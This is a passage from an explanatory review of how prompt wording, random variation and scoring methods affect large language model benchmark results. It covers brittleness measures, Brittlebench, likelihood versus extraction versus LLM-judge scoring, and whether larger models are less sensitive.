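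*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions. At ordinary temperatures of 0.7 to 1, randomness in the answers usually added more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions did. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from randomness in the answers.

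Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 replies to each. For the number of ideas per reply, the prompt explained 4% of the variance, differences between models 51%, combinations of model and prompt 11%, and chance 34%. With a single reply per prompt from one of these models, over two-thirds of the variation in the number of ideas would have been due to chance. For the originality of the ideas, the prompt explained 36% of the variance and chance only 11%. Some of that 36% is not prompt sensitivity in the sense used here, because several prompts deliberately asked for something different, for example by telling the model to avoid generic ideas. The study also did not measure correctness. The share due to chance has to be measured for each task, because it can differ threefold even between two properties of the same replies.

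Measuring the variation due to chance requires at least two runs of the same prompt. It is much better to calculate the variance between runs for each question and then average than to take the variance of the final test scores, which Wang shows wastes most of the information. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, estimates based on the final scores had about 500 times the variance of those from the question-by-question method.

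Wang also gives a correction for having only a few runs per question, and the same algebra applies to prompt versions. With only four versions, each item's share of correct answers is a rough estimate, which inflates the apparent difference between items. If the four versions in the worked example are a random sample from many possible phrasings, the corrected within-item part is 0.109 × 4/3 = 0.146, and the brittleness score rises from 0.44 to 0.59. With 15 or more versions, the correction is small.

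### Brittlebench

Brittlebench, from a team at Meta, is the largest application of this method to recent models. The figures below come from the revised version of October 2026, and earlier versions gave different ones. Romanou and colleagues used 15 kinds of change in four groups:

- changes to words, such as typos, deleted function words, extra spaces, and merged or split words
- padding, which adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text
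- additions to the prompt, such as a persona or an emotional appeal
- paraphrases, which change the vocabulary, the grammar, or both

They applied these to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, and ran smaller tests on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The main comparison covers six open models from the Qwen and Llama families and two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both since superseded. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably explains why it scored below much smaller models.

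The next table gives average accuracy on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt, and the percentage points lost under three of the changes. A negative number is an improvement.

| Model | Original accuracy | Typos | Changed grammar | Quotation marks at each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
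| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 0.6 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | −2.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | −1.8 | 21.6 |

Typos lowered every model's score by at least four points, while paraphrases had little effect except on GPT-5. The two changes differed greatly in strength, so these results don't show that models cope with paraphrases but not with spelling mistakes. The typo routine gave each word a 50% chance of being misspelled, a far higher rate than in most messages people send. Claude Opus 4.5 lost the most, 6.5 points, when the routine inserted runs of extra spaces throughout the text. The differences between models are also uncertain because they are based on only six benchmarks. For the most damaging change to words, the 95% interval runs from 4.1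 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and from 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude Opus 4.5.

It is fair to ask whether such heavily misspelled questions still mean the same thing. GPT-5, acting as the LLM judge with a higher reasoning setting, found only five failures among 2,400 altered questions, which is the source of the 99.8% mentioned earlier. Its verdicts agreed with those of human experts in 94% of cases. But both the judge and the experts saw each altered question next to its original, which makes garbled words easier to recognise. The models taking the test were not given the originals. A stronger check would give people only the altered questions and see whether their accuracy fell.

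The programming tasks are a clearer case of alterations changing more than they should have. Changes to words cut Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the damage into its programs, writing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which have the right logic but cannot run. In a programming task, the exact spelling of a name is part of the content. On GSM8K, by contrast, Llama-3.3-70B improved from 53.8% to 65.6% with material added to the prompt.

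Combining changes lowered accuracy more than making a single change. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in succession to MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by up to about 45%, and the size of the drop depended on which change came first.

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure excludes the commercial models and counts any change of order, including two neighbours with similar scores trading places. The correlation between the original and new rankings is more informative, with 1 meaning an identical ranking. In prompts without solved examples, adding a few spaces around punctuation barely affected the ranking (average correlation 0.91), but adding line breaks at each end could rearrange much of it (0.63). Rankings were generally steadier when the prompt included solved examples.

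The brittleness score was about 0.5 for most of the open models and above 0.25 for the commercial ones. With many versions, the chance that two randomly chosen versions disagree about an item is twice the within-item variance. A model with an average accuracy of 75% has a total variance of 0.1875, so a score of 0.5 means that two versions disagree on about 19% of items, not half. At 90% accuracy, the same score means that they disagree on about 9%. Brittleness scores tend to be higher on benchmarks where models already do well, as discussed in a later section.

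All these scores include any variation due to chance. Chance probably contributed little to the open models' scores, because those models ran with nearly deterministic settings. Its contribution to the commercial models' scores is unknown, so the gap between a quarter and a half may understate how much steadier the commercial models are.

Chain of thought only slightly reduced the accuracy lost to changes in wording. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 under three changes to words, accuracy fell by 2.79 points without a chain of thought (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with one (from 93.02% to 90.64%). The analysis covered tens of thousands of questions, so the 0.41-point difference is statistically significant, but too small to matter much in practice. An LLM judge also rated the written reasoning slightly lower when the question contained errors. This may partly explain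 why the benefit was so small, since reasoning that starts from a misread question can't do much to correct it.

Messing and Brittlebench measure different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Messing tested three models with four wordings of the MMLU instructions and found that average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. Prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score, which is how much that score would vary if someone repeated the evaluation with other items and prompts. If a new wording turns 20 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, the average doesn't change, but all 40 changes count towards a brittleness score. Messing also kept the questions themselves unchanged, while Brittlebench altered them. The 2.7% is reassuring for someone comparing average MMLU scores. A user who asks one question once doesn't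 benefit from averaging, so the within-item variance is more relevant to them.

The 2.7% share due to prompts depends on which prompts are included. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, because many replies to it were cut off before the answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%, but that increase would have reflected the scoring more than the model.

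### Other measures of sensitivity

Researchers have proposed many other measures, most of which use only the overall score for each version. These can miss changes in the results on individual items. For example, a second invented model has results of 1100, 0011, 1100 and 0011 on four items. It scores 50% on every version, but its success on each item depends entirely on the version. The table compares it with the model in the first worked example.

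| Measure | First model (1111, 1110, 1100, 0000) | Second model (1100, 0011, 1100, 0011) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the four versions | 75%, 75%, 50%, 25% | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Best-to-worst spread | 50 points | 0 points |
| Standard deviation over versions | 21 points | 0 points |
| Score on the worst version | 25% | 50% |
| Share of items right on every version | 25% | 0% |
| Average flip rate between two versions | 29% | 67% |
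| Brittleness score | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The spread between a model's best and worst scores across prompts, which Sclar and colleagues used to study formatting, is easy to understand and shows developers how much their choice of prompt could raise or lower the score. But it misses changes in individual answers that cancel out, and it tends to grow as the evaluator tries more prompts. It also includes chance variation, as the gap between best and worst scores did in the GSM-Symbolic dispute.

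Identifying the best prompt is just as unreliable. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts using five random samples of 200 MMLU questions. For Mistral-7B, a different prompt scored highest on each sample. The models always output their most probable token, so the rankings changed because the questions did. Clearly bad prompts stayed near the bottom, and the reshuffling was mostly among good prompts with similar scores.

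The standard deviation over prompts uses all the versions, so it depends less on one lucky or unlucky result, but it also misses changes that cancel out across items and can hide one very bad prompt among many harmless ones. A worst-prompt score reveals the bad prompt but depends more on a single result. Romanou and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Cao and colleagues argue that worst-case performance is more informative than the average because it gives a lower limit on what a model can do. That limit holds only for the prompts tested, and a model can have a low worst score simply because it is weak. A stricter measure, the share of items that the model gets right on every version, does detect changes that cancel out across items, but it can fall and never rise as the evaluator adds versions, and chance errors also lower it.

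All the measures in the table treat an answer as either right or wrong. They therefore cannot distinguish a model that gives the same wrong answer every time from one that gives a different wrong answer to each version. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index based on probabilities instead. For a set of N equivalent prompts, let *yⱼ* be the model's reply to prompt *xⱼ*, and *Lⱼ* the reply's length in tokens. The index for that set is

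ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*Lⱼ*) × |ln( P(*yⱼ* given *xᵢ*) / P(*yⱼ* given *xⱼ*) )|

To compute ψ for a set of prompts, the evaluator takes the reply to each prompt, checks how much more or less probable that reply would have been after each of the other prompts, and averages the differences on a logarithmic scale. POSIX is the average of ψ over all the sets. Suppose a model replies "B" to two prompts, with a probability of 0.8 after one and 0.6 after the other. Both differences equal ln(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.29, so ψ is 0.29 although the answer never changed. The index can thus reveal that a model is close to changing its answer.

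On MMLU, Chatterjee and colleagues measured an index of 1.11 for Llama-3-8B when they changed the prompt's template, 0.11 when they paraphrased the prompt, and 0.09 when they introduced spelling errors. For open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect on most of the eight models, all of which were small. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) also studied small models and found that the template typically influenced next-token scores more than the question did.

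Calculating POSIX requires the probability of a given reply after a given prompt, which the providers of many commercial models do not disclose. Like CheckList's paired tests, it does not measure whether the answers are correct. It can also penalise a harmless difference in style, because two replies with the same meaning can have very different probabilities.

PromptEval, a 2024 method by Polo and colleagues, estimates the whole distribution of scores over many prompts. Running every item with every prompt would take a lot of compute, so it runs only some of the combinations and estimates the rest with a statistical model. An evaluator can then read the median, the spread, or the score that 95% of prompts exceed from the distribution. The distribution is more useful than any one of these numbers, but it still describes only overall scores, so for the second model above it would be a single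 spike at 50%.

### A minimal design

Separating the effect of wording from chance requires several versions of the prompt, repeated runs of the original, and an item-by-item comparison. For example, an evaluator might take 400 items, run the original prompt four times, and run five altered versions once each, for a total of 3,600 replies. Disagreement among the four original runs estimates how often answers change by chance. If two original runs disagree on 6% of items, and an original run and an altered run disagree on 11%, the wording change accounts for roughly five percentage points of the disagreement.

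This subtraction is correct only if chance affects both versions equally. In the earlier example with success rates of 90% and 50%, two runs of version A disagreed 18% of the time, so subtracting that from the 50% disagreement between versions would give 32 points instead of the correct 16. An alteration that makes a model less certain will therefore look more damaging than it is. Running the altered versions at least twice too, even if only on some of the items, corrects this.

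The versions should differ only in ways that ought not to matter. Messing requires the task, the benchmark's content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method to stay the same. To test misspelled questions, an evaluator has to relax the rule about content and check separately that the meaning is unchanged. It is also better to choose the versions before seeing any scores, because someone who chooses afterwards can pick a flattering prompt.

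The two versions should be compared item by item, because they use the same items and differences in difficulty then mostly cancel out. Suppose a model gets 80% of 400 items right with the original prompt and 76% with an altered one. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the four-point difference has a standard error of 2.9 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose that 30 items went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. The difference is still four points, but the standard error, √(0.075 + 0.035 − 0.04²) / √400, is only 1.6 points, and the fall is statistically significant. Wang calculates that when two models are compared on HumanEval's 164 tasks, an evaluator who treats the results as separate samples can detect only a difference of about 11 points, while pairing the results and averaging them over many runs makes 2 to 4 points enough.

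Repeated runs do not make up for having too few items or prompt versions. The published uncertainty intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, are based only on reruns of the same tasks. Messing reanalysed results for 17 models under six harnesses. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, but intervals that also allowed for variation between tasks and harnesses separated none. Similarly, adding items to a test with a single prompt makes the estimated score for that prompt more precise, but another reasonable prompt might produce a different score.

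Reruns are a poor use of money if the aim is only to estimate an average score. On MMLU, Messing found that running every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget first on more questions and then on more prompts. Reruns are needed to measure how much of the flipping is due to chance, but a subset of the items is enough for that. An evaluator could repeat the prompts on 100 of the 400 items and spend the rest of the budget on additional items and versions.

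## How the scoring method can create apparent sensitivity

Every measure described so far is calculated from answers that software has marked right or wrong. The software does this either by checking the text the model wrote or by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the options. If a new prompt leads the model to phrase the same correct answer differently, the software may mark it wrong, and the result looks like prompt sensitivity.

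*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored the same stored replies with three extraction rules, the patterns software uses to find the answer in a text, and got scores from 54.59% to 90.37%. The rules alone caused the gap of almost 36 points.

### Three ways to read an answer

In likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing. The evaluator places each option after the question in turn and calculates how probable the model finds it. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) gives the usual formula for an option made up of the tokens *t₁*, *t₂* and so on:

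log P(option given question) = Σⱼ log P(*tⱼ* given the question and the tokens before *tⱼ*)

The option with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's answer. Longer options tend to get lower totals, so some evaluators divide by length. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.2, and another has three tokens with probability 0.5 each. The short option has the higher total because its overall probability is 0.2, against 0.125 for the long one, but the long option has the higher average per token.

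*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) argues for likelihood scoring because it needs no rule for finding the answer and gives the same result every time. But the method works only if the prompt leads the model to expect an answer in the form and place where the evaluator measures it. A conversational model may be about to write "The correct answer is B", in which case the probability that its reply starts with "B" is tiny, and comparing it with equally tiny probabilities for A, C and D reveals little about what the model knows. *Inference for Reasoning Models* scored one model on the same 1,000 MMLU questions in two ways. The model got 75.80% with a plain prompt and five solved examples, but only 21.10%, worse than guessing, when the evaluator compared letters at the start of a chat reply.

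The second method lets the model write a reply and then searches it for an answer. *ABCD* (2026) tries several patterns in order, first "answer is", then "Answer:", then the text of one of the options. If nothing matches, it picks an option at random, whereas many other evaluators mark the reply wrong. With a reasoning model, the software also has to avoid extracting answers that the model considered and rejected. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) describes a case where one rule took an answer from the middle of the chain of thought and missed the final answer because of its formatting.

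An LLM judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decides whether the reply matches the reference. The table shows how two extraction rules and a judge score replies to the first section's question about operations X and Y. The correct answer is B. The replies are invented, but *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that request the first two formats.

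| Reply | Rule: the letter after "Answer:" | Rule: the first lone capital from A to D | A competent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: B | B, right | B, right | Right |
| I have chosen option B | Nothing found, wrong | B, right | Right |
| A larger share survives operation X, so B | Nothing found, wrong | A, wrong | Right |
| Operation X | Nothing found, wrong | Nothing found, wrong | Right |

The model can answer correctly in every row. An evaluator who used the first rule and changed only the requested format would see accuracy fall from 100% to zero.

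### Scores that stop moving under a judge

Hua and colleagues asked how much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from such misreadings. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they used 12 prompt templates, mostly written by GPT-4o. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, they scored the open models by likelihood and compared the results with Gemini 2.0 Flash's judgments of the models' written replies.

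On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25% and 90% under likelihood scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The 25% score is no better than guessing, so likelihood scoring with the worst template was no longer measuring Gemma's knowledge of science. Under the judge, Gemma averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The paper also reports a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates and is probably a misprint for 1.7.

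Model rankings also became steadier. The next table shows the average correlation between the rankings from two templates, for the same models under both methods.

| Benchmark | Method before the judge | Correlation with that method | Correlation with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Likelihood | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (science questions) | Likelihood | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Likelihood | 0.15 | 0.50 |
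| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | Word overlap with the reference | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | Extraction and algebraic comparison | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On NarrativeQA, the word-overlap method gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the reference is "50 years". On MATH, the scoring software can detect that two differently written expressions are equal, and its rankings were as stable as those of the language-model judge. The scoring method therefore needs to recognise equivalent answers, and using a language model is only one way to do that.

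The multiple-choice comparison also changed both the scoring method and what was scored, because the models wrote full replies for the judge but nothing under likelihood scoring. A good extraction rule applied to the same replies might also have removed most of the variation.

A judge that accepted every reply would produce no variation, so low variation alone does not show that a judge marks replies correctly. Hua and colleagues therefore had three students mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, with one model per benchmark. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's (a kappa of 0.92 overall). Agreement was weakest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, where the students also disagreed more among themselves. The overall agreement is good evidence that the large swings under likelihood scoring came mainly from the scoring method.

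### Stable averages and unstable items

The students' marks are also the best evidence that the models were sensitive to the template. Hua and colleagues report that 88% of questions on SimpleQA (short factual questions) got the same mark under all 12 templates, as did 86% on ARC-Challenge but only 52% on GPQA. Gemma-2-9B therefore got 24 of the 50 GPQA questions right under some templates and wrong under others. A rigid extraction rule cannot have caused these differences, because people read the replies.

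Requiring 12 identical marks is a strict test, but the study also reports a kappa of 0.67 for agreement between templates on GPQA. For right-or-wrong marks, one minus this kappa equals the brittleness score from the previous section, including the correction for having few versions. The brittleness score is therefore 0.33 on GPQA, 0.23 on ARC-Challenge and 0.21 on SimpleQA. Whatever the model's accuracy, a score of 0.33 means two randomly chosen templates disagree on at most about 16% of the GPQA questions.

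These changes largely cancel out in the average. Many of the unstable GPQA answers were probably guesses, since the questions are very hard for a model of Gemma's size and a small change in the prompt can easily change a guess. That would make the instability less alarming, but it would still come from the model rather than the scoring method.

### One model between 31% and 89%

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) reports a much less reassuring result for newer models. It tested 12 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 3,679 four-option questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. Each model answered every question under 26 configurations. In 24 of them, one of four prompt templates was paired with one of six option orders, and the answer was extracted from the model's reply. The other two used likelihood scoring.

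Gemma4-31b, which ranked first under the standard configuration, scored 30.6% under its worst configuration and 88.6% under its best.

| How the prompt presented the options | Result of gemma4-31b | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Letters followed by a full stop | 87.3% to 88.6% | gemma4-31b in all six orders |
| Letters in parentheses | 81.5% to 82.5% | gemma4-31b in all six orders |
| Letters, with an instruction to pick the best choice | 74.2% to 75.2% | gemma4-31b in four orders, qwen3-14b in two |
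| Numbers | At most 60.2%, and at most 52.5% in one order | qwen3-14b in all six orders |
| Not shown; likelihood scoring | Ninth and tenth of 12 | llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b, once each |

Because gemma4-31b was neither first nor second in any of the six configurations with numbered options, the runner-up's score in each is an upper limit on its score. If the two likelihood configurations are excluded, as someone who rejects likelihood scoring would do, the number of models that ever take first place falls from four to two. However, gemma4-31b's scores still differ by at least 88.6 − 52.5 = 36 points, compared with 58 when all configurations are included.

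Some of those 36 points come from how replies were scored, not from changes of answer. The study stopped each reply after eight tokens and marked it wrong if the software found no letter or number in it. With numbered options, no model scored above 62.8%, although 11 of the 12 did better than that under the standard configuration. It seems unlikely that models from four families would all get so many more science questions wrong just because "B" became "2". More likely, many replies gave the answer in a form the rule missed. The rule for letters could also mistake the word "a" for option A, because it converts each reply to capitals before looking for a lone letter from A to D. Parupudi leaves it to future work to separate unreadable replies from wrong ones.

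To compare the causes of the spread, the study counted the questions that a model got right under every variant of one choice, with the other choices held at the standard configuration. On average, models got 60% of questions right under all six option orders, 40% under all four templates, and 31% under both extraction and likelihood scoring. They got only 11% right under all 26 configurations. Changing the scoring method had a larger effect than reordering the options, even though it had fewer variants and so fewer chances to change a result.

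But the likelihood prompts contained only the question and the word "Answer:", without the list of options. Without its list, a question that begins "Which of the following" is a different question and sometimes an unanswerable one, so the change did not fully preserve meaning. Some of the damage that Parupudi attributes to scoring therefore comes from the missing options.

The study compared neighbouring models in the ranking on the questions that both answered stably, meaning right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26. Five of the 11 pairs had identical results on these questions, and four differed on a single question. In the other two pairs, the models differed on some questions but had equal scores. Parupudi concludes that these stable questions do not support the order of the models.

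That is true, but the test was very unlikely to produce any other result. A question separates two models only if one answers it correctly all 26 times and the other answers it incorrectly all 26 times. A model that guessed independently among four options would be wrong all 26 times with probability 0.75²⁶, or about 0.06%. Real guesses are not independent, but a model that doesn't know an answer will still often guess it at least once, and the question then counts as unstable. Each pair of models shared only 72 to 336 stable questions out of 3,679. Parupudi does not claim that the models are equally good, and the finding is weak evidence that they are.

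### Separating the model from the instrument

The two studies support a narrower conclusion than either title suggests. Hua and colleagues show that a model's average accuracy can be nearly constant across templates when the scoring method recognises correct answers in any form, though individual answers may still vary. Parupudi shows that a score from a single harness can reflect the harness as much as the model, and that changing the harness can change which model ranks first. Parupudi's large swings are compatible with Hua and colleagues' results because Parupudi used the kinds of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise.

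Changing from likelihood scoring to written replies can raise or lower a model's score. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that likelihood scoring gave lower average scores across its models than written replies did on every multiple-choice benchmark. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found differences in both directions on a cybersecurity test. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% under likelihood scoring and 45.7% when it wrote its answers, while Qwen3.6 went from 59.2% to 85.9%, so the scoring method determined which of the two models scored far higher.

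Rescoring stored replies can show how much of a score change comes from misread replies and how much from different answers. Suppose a new template lowers a model's score by 20 points, but a careful reader who marks the same replies finds a drop of only five. Misreading then accounts for 15 points, and changes in the answers account for the other five. This check would help explain large effects such as the one Su and colleagues found, where GPT-4o's MMLU score ranged from 33% to 79%, with an average of 69%, depending on the character between the solved examples. The 33% score could reflect replies in an unexpected format, wrong answers, or both.

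A reply in the wrong format can still be a fault. If a prompt asks for only a letter so that a program can read it, the program can't use a paragraph, even a correct one. But this is a failure to follow an instruction rather than to know the answer, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two. Evaluators can report the share of unreadable replies separately. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports that this share was 0% for every model and benchmark when its models reasoned before answering, so missing answers can't explain changes in those scores.

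### The sensitivity of the judges

Replacing a rigid rule with a language model judge doesn't fully remove the problem, because the judge's verdict can also depend on wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this for 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge received an item under two equivalent instructions, such as asking whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". The team also repeated each instruction unchanged so that they could subtract the judge's random variation.

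Rewording changed the verdict on an additional 5.7% of items when judges assessed factual statements, 4.5% when they chose the better of two replies, 3.4% when they chose the more relevant of two passages, and 18.1% when they rated the coherence of a summary from one to five. Much of the last figure was due to the scale, since grouping the ratings into "high" and "low" cut it to 7.4%. Judges from the same developer tend to behave alike, and once the team allowed for this, only the effects on summaries and factual statements were clearly large enough to matter in practice.

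These percentages probably overstate the problem for an exam with an answer key. Judges in *JudgeSense* had to decide whether a statement was true, while Hua and colleagues' judge only had to compare a reply with a reference answer. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the average scores barely changed. The variation across templates differed in one case. For replies written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the standard deviation was 0.5 points under the GPT judge and 2.0 points under the Gemini judge. The replies came from the same model and templates, so most of that larger variation probably came from the judge.

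Judges are less reliable when they compare two good replies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged 29 pairs of replies 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. GPT-4o-mini favoured the reply it saw first in 21 of the 29 pairs, and switching to an equivalent judging prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. The sample was small, and the pairs were deliberately close in quality, so these rates describe difficult comparisons.

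A reply's style can also affect the judge's verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured judges' bias towards particular formatting and found baseline values from 0.10 to 0.76, depending on the judge. A new prompt often changes the style of a reply. If it makes a model use more headings and bullet points, a biased judge may report a change in quality even when the content is the same. A judge that is equally strict with every reply would shift the average score but create much less apparent sensitivity.

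A judge can also overrule a correct answer key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested whether judges follow the key in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) by replacing reference answers with wrong ones and telling 13 judges to mark replies against the reference provided. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it often rejected replies that matched the new reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The random replacements were often absurd, and GPT-4o's accuracy was higher with plausible ones, at 77.1%. In an ordinary test the reference is usually right, but the same kind of conflict arises when the judge holds a false belief.

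That conflict becomes more likely when the judge has less knowledge than the model it grades. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that when judges first answer the question themselves, a judge confident in its own wrong answer may mark a correct reply as wrong. A reliable reference answer reduces this risk, but references can be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that, among 624 answers to open questions, judging against references wrongly accepted five and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references omitted acceptable answers. If a prompt leads a capable model to give a correct answer that the references omit, the prompt will appear to have made the model worse.

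A judge is not always the better choice for multiple-choice questions. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) compared its judge with human markers, found that the judge gave too much credit on a multilingual version of MMLU, and went back to extracting the answer letter with a rule. The rule found no answer in only 1.5% of 345,600 replies. The study kept the judge for free-form answers, where no simple rule would work. An evaluator can also combine the methods by extracting the answer where the format is clear, sending the remaining replies to a judge, and having people check a sample from every version of the prompt. Every version needs checking because an error rate that differs between prompts creates apparent sensitivity.

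## Whether more capable models are less sensitive, and how high scores obscure it

On balance, recent studies suggest that larger and newer models change their answers somewhat less often when someone rewords a prompt, but with so many exceptions that nobody can infer a model's sensitivity from its size. The measures also conflict, since the number of unstable answers can fall while the brittleness score rises as accuracy approaches 100%. The few items that are still unstable at that point are hard to study with a test of ordinary length.

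### Evidence for a decline

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, published in August 2026, reports the most regular decline with size. It covers 50 open models from six families, including Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral. Instead of counting changed answers, it measures how a model combines the words of a question. The software hides every possible subset of the words and records how strongly the model still favours the correct answer. An interaction is the effect that a group of words has together, beyond the effects of its parts. For two words *a* and *b* it is

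I(*a*, *b*) = v(both) − v(only *a*) − v(only *b*) + v(neither)

where v is the log-odds of the correct answer when the model sees only those words. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither means alone. If v is 1.5 with both words, 0.3 and 0.4 with one of them, and 0.2 with neither, the interaction is 1.0.

The study then repeats the calculation with a slightly different template, for example with "ANSWERS" in place of "Answers". It divides the change in each important interaction by the average of the interaction's magnitudes under the two templates. The result is 0 if nothing changed, 0.67 if the interaction doubled, and 2 if it reversed its sign. The average scores over many questions ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Within each series, larger models had lower scores.

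Even the lowest score is high, and most of the improvement came from interactions between a few words. Interactions involving many words stayed almost as unstable in large models as in small ones. The measure also counts changes that a user would never notice, since 60% to 80% of the important interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. The study is good evidence that larger models process a question more steadily, but weaker evidence of how often their answers change.

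Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, measured whether the answers themselves changed. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews (IMDB) to GPQA. They asked each question in 24 configurations, combining two phrasings, two or four solved examples, two temperatures, and three levels of noise, such as a random 70-character string at each end. They counted a model as robust on a question only if all 24 outputs were the same. Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On IMDB, every model scored between 95% and 97%, but robustness ranged from 81% to 94%. They conclude that robustness follows once models master a task, and that researchers could put less effort into measuring it separately.

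Most of that correlation probably comes from differences between tasks. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, while the models were often close on any one dataset. The result therefore shows that models are steadier on easy tasks, but it does not establish that better models are steadier on the same task. One comparison within a task suggests that robustness also depends a good deal on the model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but their robustness was 78% and 56%.

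The paper also reports that models were far more robust than chance would predict. Its chance baseline for a model with 97% accuracy is 0.97²⁴, or about 48%. This assumes that the model is equally likely to fail on every question, which isn't true of any real test. A model that always missed the same three questions out of 100 would have 97% accuracy and could still be robust on every question. Beating the baseline shows only that some questions are harder than others or, in the terms used earlier, that the brittleness score is below 1.

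The same paper reprints results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. These results show what happens when models do badly. ToRR's robustness score is one minus the average gap between the best and worst result on each item. Here are the results for six of the 14 models on its financial questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 0.55 |
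| Llama 3.1 405B | 36% | 0.49 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 28% | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 19% | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.63 |

The model that got almost everything wrong was the most robust of the 14, because it failed whatever the prompt looked like. Sensitivity can therefore rise as models improve from very poor to mediocre, then fall as they become good. Studies that cover different parts of that range may reach opposite conclusions about whether larger models are less sensitive.

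### Evidence against a general decline

Kostić and colleagues found that larger models tended to lose more accuracy on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of model size and points lost. Larger models tended to lose fewer points on two other tests, with correlations of −0.47 on SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage, and −0.67 on AMEGA, which asks for free-form answers to clinical questions. They conclude that scale does not reliably make models more robust.

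Guessing explains much of the MMLU result. A model that guesses at random still scores about 25% on four-option questions, whatever the wording, so rewording can't lower a very weak model's score by much. The table shows the same losses in three ways, using the paper's scores for two model families.

| Model | Original MMLU accuracy | Points lost to synonyms | Share of accuracy above 25% lost | Increase in number of errors |
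|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% | 40% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% | 29% |
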